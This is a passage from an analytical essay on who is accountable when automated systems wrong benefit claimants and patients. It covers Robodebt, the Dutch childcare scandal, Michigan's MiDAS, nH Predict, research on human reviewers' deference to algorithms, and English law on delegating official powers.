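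From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. Some went to addresses that people had left years before. The letters gave no telephone number for the compliance division, because the department wanted to force people to reply online. They asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the benefits service Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide, and some of their families named the scheme as a factor.

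### "No change" and "last resort"

When newspapers began reporting demonstrably false debts in December 2016, the department replied that it had not changed how it assessed income and used averaging only as a last resort. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, publicly warned about averaging in 2017. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

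Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, improved some of the procedures but left averaging in place. His office also responded to criticism by using information about individual recipients in the media, which the royal commission called an abuse of his power. The department publicised that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics took this to mean that 20% of the letters were wrong. The department denied that it had an error rate, but the 80% figure did not prove that the debts were accurate, because averaging had produced many of them.

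Australia had several institutions that could have stopped the scheme. In early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the legal advice behind it. Officials at Social Services first held back the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false account of how the scheme had since been adjusted. The Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted this for years. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept using averages for everyone else. Nobody published the rulings, so other recipients couldn't rely on them.

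In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised. The scheme ended only after recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the solicitor-general, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on them that November, more than four years after cabinet approved the scheme.

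### Three investigations of the same officials

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a A$112 million class action settlement (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The plaintiffs' lawyers later challenged that settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million for the harm the scheme had caused. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, twelve years after the online system began.

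The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, found that Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately set out to mislead cabinet. It also found that Campbell had known the cabinet paper was misleading and had said nothing. It rejected part of Morrison's evidence as untrue and concluded that he had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the proposal no longer included the need for new legislation. But it accepted that Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015, was entitled to trust the assurance in the paper. It left Parliament and the voters to judge her responsibility as the minister in charge of the department.

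A second inquiry looked at whether public servants had broken their code of conduct. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had committed 97 breaches between them. Campbell accounted for 12, including failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice, and restarting averaging in August 2017 when she knew or should have known that the debts might be wrong. Her successor, Renée Leon, accounted for 13, partly for telling the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". The inquiry did not find it proven that Campbell had misled cabinet, so two official investigations disagree about one of the most serious charges.

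Campbell and Leon had already left the federal public service, so the commissioner could not punish them. For five years, they must disclose the findings if asked when they apply to work there again. The four who were still public servants faced reprimands, fines or demotions, though one retired before the penalty took effect.

The royal commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It argued that it could not impose penalties and that the royal commission had already explored the facts, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. An inspector then found that the anti-corruption commission's head, Paul Brereton, had ties to one of the six and had not properly withdrawn from the decision. That finding led to the decision being overturned, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Two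 found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission began its investigation in April 2025 and published its report in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two people who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they prepared the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption. Morrison said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the commission had also cleared him of misleading cabinet.

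The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, an outcome De Somerville called "grossly disappointing". It thought there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, since their key admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. Such rules make it easier to get officials to explain themselves, but here they also made it harder to punish them, so a country may have to decide whether it wants explanations or punishment more.

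Three ministers, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, said in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that all the investigations following the royal commission were complete. The government then released the chapter of the royal commission's report that had been sealed since 2023, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. By late 2026, no sanctions against officials were pending, and victims were still waiting for compensation.

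### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of errors and passed the riskiest to officials. The model had learned from earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

People at the tax authority chose that indicator under political pressure. A much-publicised fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013 had led parliament and the cabinet to demand a tougher approach. Officials also read the law on childcare benefits as all or nothing. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 a year and the allowance covered €9,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €600 of the remaining €1,000, the authority would demand back the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court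 for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019.

In an essay on automated government, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the number of wrongly accused families at roughly 35,000. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The essay also reports that the authorities took more than 2,000 children into care, though that figure alone doesn't show how many were removed because of the debts. The self-learning model selected whom officials would examine, but officials made the accusations and applied the all-or-nothing rule, so the essay overstates the model's role when it describes the system as having accused the families. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents for using the same childminding agency, a decision that didn't require a learning system.

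In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had treated one such group unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that year. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out, and members of parliament struggled for years to get complete answers. In May 2020 the authority admitted that it had given about 11,000 people extra scrutiny because of a second nationality.

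Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which assigned responsibility to the tax authority, ministers, parliament for passing a harsh law and the judges who had upheld it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Rutte stayed on as caretaker, did well in the election two months later and led the next government. Victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality, so one public body paid another. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation.

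### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It compared benefit claims with employers' records and could determine by itself that a claimant had committed fraud. One of its methods closely resembled Robodebt's. MiDAS spread the earnings an employer reported for a three-month quarter evenly over the weeks of that quarter, so someone who lost their job halfway through appeared to have been working while claiming benefits.

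The agency bought the system from private contractors, and its managers let it decide fraud cases automatically. Claimants got a multiple-choice questionnaire, often in an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software could treat the claim as fraudulent. State law then allowed a penalty of four times the disputed sum, which the agency could collect from wages and tax refunds.

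The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that about 93% were wrong. It had demanded $19,910 in penalties and interest from one of these claimants, Grant Bauserman, and seized his tax refunds before accepting that he had been entitled to his benefits.

The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015, after claimants had sued, and later refunded money. But the state fought Bauserman's class action for seven years. It argued first that he had sued too late, and then that nobody could claim damages from it for breaches of the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, and the state agreed that autumn to pay $20 million. The agency's director had moved to another post in 2017. The settlement made the state liable but did not determine who had decided to treat claimants' silence as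 proof.

### Arkansas and Idaho: fewer hours of care

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and judged how many hours of care they needed. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced the nurse's judgement with an algorithm licensed from a group of academic researchers. Nurses entered answers to a long questionnaire, and the software sorted people into about twenty groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

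Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. The nurse could not tell her why. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, people with such conditions lost between 20 and 50% of their care in the two states. Officials in Arkansas defended the algorithm as more objective than the nurses, who had given similar people different numbers of hours.

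Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also write that no one, including its creators, could fully explain the Arkansas system. That was true of the officials who ran it, but people had written down its rules, and lawyers for the recipients traced particular mistakes. By questioning witnesses, they found that the company that programmed the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which had distorted the results for well over a hundred people.

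In 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The state courts did not have to decide whether the algorithm was any good.

From 2011, Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health care for people on low incomes, used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some of them asked why their budgets had fallen, the state called the formula a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose it. The formula was a spreadsheet that its developers had based on a small sample after discarding most of their records because of errors. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to fair procedure. In a settlement covering about 4,000 people, the state agreed to develop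 a new tool.

### South Africa: when a loan counts as income

South Africa's case is still in the courts. In 2020 its social security agency introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about US$23) a month, for people with no income and no other grant. Regulations issued in April 2022 allowed only online applications and relied on automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the bank check could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. Applicants could appeal only online.

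The government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. About 16 million received the grant at first, but only 5.6 million did in 2022, and the government cut the budget by billions of rand. The drop doesn't show how many people the system wrongly refused, since some may have found work or not reapplied. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026.

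### Taxpayers paid, and few officials did

| Programme | What victims got | Who answered | Criminal proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A$746 million in refunds; settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | 12 people who breached the public service code; two corruption findings | No referral to prosecutors |
| Dutch childcare benefits | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim | A junior minister and later the whole cabinet resigned | Prosecutors declined to investigate |
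| MiDAS | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | The state, as defendant; director moved to another post | Civil suits only |
| Arkansas and Idaho | An end to the disputed systems | The state departments, as defendants | Civil suits only |
| South Africa | A ruling against the regulations, under appeal | The government, as defendant | Civil suit only |

Victims were more likely to get money than to see anyone punished, and the money came from taxpayers, who include the victims. Danaher expected the same with robots, reasoning that nobody would deserve punishment. In Australia, however, investigators did find people at fault. The four who were still public servants faced penalties at work, but those who had left could not be penalised this way. The two found corrupt avoided prosecution because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

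The Dutch cabinet resigned without a finding that every member was personally to blame. They took responsibility because of the offices they held, as Lord Carrington had done in 1982. This was faster than the Australian investigations and didn't require proof of what anyone knew or intended, but voters soon reversed much of its effect. The American courts did even less to identify individuals, because a judge can order a department to stop or pay without establishing which manager made the decision.

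### Simple software and human choices

Most of these systems had little in common with Matthias's learning lift. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, MiDAS matched records and counted days, and Idaho's tool was a spreadsheet. Some faults were ordinary errors. Robodebt, for example, counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. But the central calculation did what its designers intended, so more reliable software would still have produced unlawful debts.

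These systems behaved predictably, so the knowledge condition for blame was often easy to meet. Australian officials had the 2014 legal advice, the comparison with hand-calculated debts and the pilot results. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in early 2016 that the new process could not gather the information it needed, and wrote directly to Campbell a year later. Dutch officials had Palmen's memo. The person in charge could still claim that the warning had never reached them, but Gordon de Brouwer, the Australian public service commissioner, rejected that excuse: "Simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it."

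De Brouwer's view matches most philosophers' view of John, who threw away the booklet. It is harder to apply to a minister whose staff had removed the warning from the paper in front of him. The royal commission thought that Morrison should have asked, because he had seen the earlier warning. But it excused Payne, who had also received the brief containing that warning. Reasonable people can disagree about whether each minister should have asked, but the answer does not depend on the software.

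The programmes also made the people they accused prove their innocence, which caused much of the harm. An agency that has to prove a debt will find errors in its calculation when it looks for evidence. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, the agency looked for no further evidence if the person didn't reply, so false debts and real ones looked the same in its records. People who were ill, had moved or could not use the website were the least able to reply, and so the most likely to appear guilty. Someone had to decide that silence would count against people, and a caseworker could have applied the same rule by hand.

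So people could be blamed for these programmes, but for years there were gaps in answerability and accountability. A recipient who asked how the department had calculated her debt got no explanation, and the bodies that could demand one were deceived or ignored. Closing those gaps took work that no recipient could have done alone. The royal commission needed ten months, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents from the government to establish who had known what.

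### How much carries over to systems that learn

These cases are a biased sample because governments and courts investigate scandals, which tend to leave behind ignored memos and complaints from lawyers. Harm that nobody could have foreseen would leave no such memo and might never lead to an inquiry, so the cases can't show that blameless harm never happens. They give better grounds for doubting officials who blame the software before anyone has checked the files.

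The Dutch model most resembles the systems that worried Matthias, because it learned from examples. But people chose nationality as an indicator, and investigators could discover this. If the designers had left nationality out, the model might have picked up a substitute that nobody had chosen or noticed, such as a combination of postcode and family size. An inquiry could then blame the designers only for failing to test whether the model treated foreign parents differently. That would be a weaker charge, but still a serious one if the test was easy to run.

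In the most useful check on Robodebt, staff calculated a set of debts by hand and compared the results. This check did not depend on how the software worked, so an agency can do the same with a model that nobody understands, as long as people can still decide the sample cases properly themselves. Three questions also stay the same whether or not the software learns: whether the law allows the system, who has to prove what, and whether a person can reach someone by telephone.

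A learning system's decision is harder to reconstruct than one of Robodebt's. Anyone with the employer's figure can repeat Robodebt's division years later, but to repeat a learning system's decision, an inquiry needs the exact version that was running that day and the data it received. An agency that didn't save them may be unable to explain the decision. Officials might be to blame for not keeping those records, but the person affected would still have no explanation.

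The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, open their rules to independent experts and consider giving a body the power to audit them. More than three years later, the government has set no date for draft rules, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, which covers a November 2026 study by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation. The centre warned that Robodebt could happen again. Its main example is the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses to decide how much home help older people get. The tool has often rated their needs too low, and the assessors who visit them are not allowed to correct the result.

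## Does a human reviewer keep a person responsible?

The most common remedy for automated decisions is a human in the loop, who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. Governments expect this person to catch mistakes and to answer for any that get through. Australia's aged-care assessors, however, take part in every case but have no say in the software's result.

An approval is the reviewer's own decision only if she has time to look at the case, information beyond the recommendation to check it against, and enough competence to recognise a bad recommendation. She also needs the authority to refuse one, and protection from a worse appraisal or a heavier workload if she does. Time, information and competence give her the knowledge that blame requires, and authority and protection give her control. The Arkansas nurses, for example, had met their patients but had no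 authority to add a single hour of care.

### Two hundred cases a day

Suppose a benefits office sends one reviewer 200 recommendations a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each, including the time to open the file. If 10 of the 200 are wrong and she catches half of them, five wrong decisions go out with her signature each day, or 1,100 over 220 working days.

If the reviewer never rejects a sound recommendation, she has still halved the number of errors. But 190 of the 200 recommendations are sound, and if she wrongly rejects five of those (2.6%), the office makes ten wrong decisions a day, as many as it would have made without her. The review may be worthwhile even then, because her wrong rejections result in paying people who aren't entitled, which usually does less harm than cutting off people who are. The office can't know whether it is worthwhile unless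 somebody also checks a sample of her decisions.

Spending ten minutes on each case would take more than 33 hours a day, or the full working day of at least four reviewers. An agency that bought the software to save on staff has little reason to hire them.

### What governments assumed

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's output, and some called for "meaningful" human input. All three approaches relied on people to judge how good the output was and to choose when to override it. Green concluded from the research available at the time that people mostly couldn't do this well. Green also thought the policies did harm, because the promise of review made faulty systems look safe to adopt and let vendors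 and agencies avoid answering for the results.

Green proposed "institutional oversight" as an alternative. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public would have to approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could start. The benefits office, for instance, would have to disclose beforehand that its reviewer catches only half the errors, so whoever approved the system would be knowingly accepting the other half.

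Green has repeatedly raised the problem of workload. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he told the Financial Times that human overseers of systems such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

The 2022 review came out before most officials had used a language model, and much of its evidence concerned risk scores. Later experiments support its pessimistic conclusion about how well people detect errors, but they also include cases where human review worked.

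### Do reviewers defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, urged researchers to take such biases in government seriously. Their earlier experiments in the Netherlands had produced more complicated results.

In the first experiment, 605 people judged teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants again followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged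 to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more alert to discrimination.

It is reassuring that the officials didn't treat a machine as a special authority. But the experiments compared machine advice with human advice, so an official who signed whatever either one recommended would show no automation bias, even though she wasn't deciding for herself. A short survey experiment also can't reproduce the conditions of reviewing two hundred files in a day.

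Experiments that plant errors in a language model's advice have found more deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% for their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the others. Competence, training and the freedom to ignore the advice didn't fully protect them from its errors.

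Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants solved puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, participants scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone, and when it was wrong, they scored 15 points lower. Using it also made them more confident, even after mistakes. In a later experiment, the researchers paid participants for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback. Scores improved, but wrong advice still lowered them.

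In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested a common suggestion, having the system explain itself, on 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A caseworker would therefore probably gain more from a link to the claimant's payslip than from an explanation of why the claim should fail.

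*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations useful only under certain conditions, especially when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to look closely. Spatola's own research found that systems that give direct answers, instead of helping people think a question through, were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later went wrong, its users missed even obvious errors. A reviewer may therefore perform best in the first week, which is when an agency is most likely to test her.

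Skill can fade as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres introduced AI for some examinations. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared the two periods, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

Even a little extra work can discourage people from rejecting an AI's suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many offices add this kind of work by requiring a written justification for departing from a recommendation but none for following it.

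### Where people caught the errors

The best evidence for human review in government comes from Allegheny County. For a time, a technical fault caused its child-welfare tool to show call screeners some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), that the screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the screeners about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could assess the case without the score.

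Screeners also reduced the tool's racial disparities. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the Allegheny tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The screeners' actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

In medicine, Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied more than 460,000 women in Germany's breast-screening programme. Doctors who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, without calling back more women for further tests. The doctors chose when to use the software, so this was not a randomised trial. If a doctor marked a scan as normal but the software rated it as highly suspicious, it prompted her to look again, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed such prompts. The doctor had to make her own judgement before she saw the prompt,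 which a reviewer who sees a recommendation first doesn't have to do.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People who outperformed the AI tended to do even better with its help, but when the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse.

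The case for public bodies using human review as quality control weakens as AI systems improve. Rare errors are also harder to spot. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. An agency might still want a reviewer who can answer for the decision by giving the claimant reasons, but the reviewer can do that only after reading the file, not just the score.

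### Near misses in British councils

For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 British policymakers, practitioners and voluntary-sector professionals between June and August 2025. Several had seen colleagues trust AI output without thinking much about it. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary contained something completely different. If she had not read it, the interviewee said, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

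Review worked there, probably because the social worker knew what the assessment was supposed to say. A manager who saw only a tidy summary would have had little reason to suspect it. Interviewees also reported that council staff secretly use ChatGPT and paste confidential case notes into it, and one said that well over a thousand users a month visited the site from one council. When staff hide their use of AI, whoever signs the final document may not know there is machine output to check.

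The study looked closely at services for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where the law requires an individual plan for each child. Interviewees described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI lack the authority or ability to intervene. Councils rarely discussed error rates or near misses when they assessed their tools. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and few councils could find out from their own records.

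### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made fatal mistakes while flying by hand. Much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. Elish pointed out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

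People in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the road but was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had chosen to have one person in the car instead of two, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Vasquez deserved some blame, but too little fell on the people who had made an attentive driver the last safeguard.

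Experiments suggest that observers divide blame this way. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people who was to blame for crashes in which a human and a computer shared control of a car. If only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more. If both had made mistakes, people blamed the human more.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% of those told that AI had detected the bleed held the radiologist liable. Among those told that AI had missed it too, 50% did, close to the 56% among those told nothing about AI.

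Both studies measured blame. Awad's team compared the human with the machine, and Bernstein's compared a human who disagreed with the machine to one who agreed. Together, the results imply that a reviewer can expect more blame than the software, but less if she agrees with it than if she disagrees. That gives her a reason to approve its decision even when she has doubts, in addition to the protection from punishment that earlier experiments found for people who delegate to a machine.

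### nH Predict: an estimate and two reviewers

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, pays private insurers to run alternative plans called Medicare Advantage. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages nursing-home stays for many of these plans. Its program nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with 6 million earlier patients.

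Two kinds of reviewer consider a case between that estimate and a refusal to pay, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who alone can refuse payment. The company says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help decide when to review a case.

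Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that showed how the company measured the coordinators. In 2022, the company expected them to keep their patients' total stay within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated. In 2023, it narrowed this to less than 1%, so patients whose estimates added up to 100 days could together stay about 101.

One coordinator had 27 patients, and 40 in a very busy week. If each of the 27 had an estimate of 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the 1% allowance would be less than five days. A single patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed the allowance for all 27, unless others went home early. The target never forbade an extra day for any particular patient, but each extra day counted against the person who asked for it.

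Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told Ross and Herman that the company fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the one for length of stay. When families shouted at her, she told them that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. But in 2021 a supervisor had told staff that one physician who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The patients in at least two of the disputed cases still needed intravenous antibiotics.

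The company disputes much of this. A spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, relied on company-wide data and did not apply to individual patients. A senior manager said the company didn't know of the complaints about the physician and that it trains physicians to read the whole file. Another spokesperson said in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that the predictions "are estimates only".

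At least one case suggests otherwise. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A naviHealth physician cited that figure in arguing that she no longer qualified. Her insurer, which was not part of UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

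On these accounts, each reviewer lacked something that the other had:

| What a reviewer needs | Care coordinator | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 27 patients, at one point 40 | A supervisor put poor decisions down to the volume of cases |
| Information | Spoke to patients and gathered their records | Had the file, but one reportedly did not read all of it |
| Competence | Nurse, therapist or similar | Doctor with 8 to 12 weeks' company training |
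| Authority to give more days | Yes, according to the company; former staff say most of their requests failed | Yes |
| No penalty for giving them | No, because of the target | Not publicly known |

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's whole service in 2019, so the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the estimate and how much to stricter management.

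Most of the families' claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. Their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, required the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and physicians, how its AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, and whether the program's makers designed it to replace doctors' judgement. It did not require the company to disclose the source code. Records of targets and training are probably more useful than the code, because the dispute is about how much freedom the staff had.

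The court left open whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the families until 14 October to name their experts.

### When a signature counts

A reviewer who has the time, information, competence and authority to overrule the software, and no reason to fear doing so, is responsible for her decision much as an official working without it would be. If an Allegheny screener had followed a score that she could see was wrong, she would have deserved blame. But she would have been responsible only for that case, and the people who chose the tool and decided what she would see would still be responsible for those choices.

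Whether the reviewer with 200 cases a day is to blame for missing a mistake depends on how long it would take to find. If the first page of the file is a payslip that contradicts the recommendation, the 2.4 minutes she has for each case are enough, and she is to blame for missing it. If the error would take twenty minutes to find, the manager who set the caseload is to blame, even though her signature makes it look like her fault. She arguably has a duty to tell someone that the pace is impossible, though people who fear for their jobs have some excuse for staying quiet.

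Whatever legal test of meaningful involvement applies, an agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. It can add recommendations it knows to be wrong to their daily cases, count how many they reject, and stop the rest before they take effect. It can also check how long reviewers keep each file open and what happened to the last few who rejected a recommendation. A low rejection rate alone doesn't prove much, since a good system gives reviewers few reasons to reject its recommendations. But if half the planted errors get through and the manager changes nothing, the manager knows that wrong decisions will keep going out and can't reasonably blame the reviewer who signs them.

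## What does the law require of officials who rely on a machine?

An agency can test whether its reviewers decide cases or only sign off on them. Courts asked the same question about officials long before computers, because a legislature that gives someone a power usually expects that person to exercise it personally.

### Powers that officials can't pass on

English courts presume that whoever receives a power from Parliament must exercise it personally, unless the statute allows them to pass it on. In *Allingham v Minister of Agriculture* (1948), a committee had the power to tell farmers what to grow on particular land. It decided that a farmer should grow sugar beet, but left its executive officer to choose the field. The court held the order invalid because the committee had to choose the field itself, even if the officer knew the land better.

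This presumption would bring government to a halt if it applied strictly to ministers. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision and no minister had considered it. The company lost. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many powers to exercise them all personally, so an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own. But the minister must answer to Parliament for the decision, and for giving important work to an official who is too junior.

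Some powers still belong to the minister alone. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from detention without trial in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order to detain him, but the court read the legislation as requiring the secretary of state to consider it personally.

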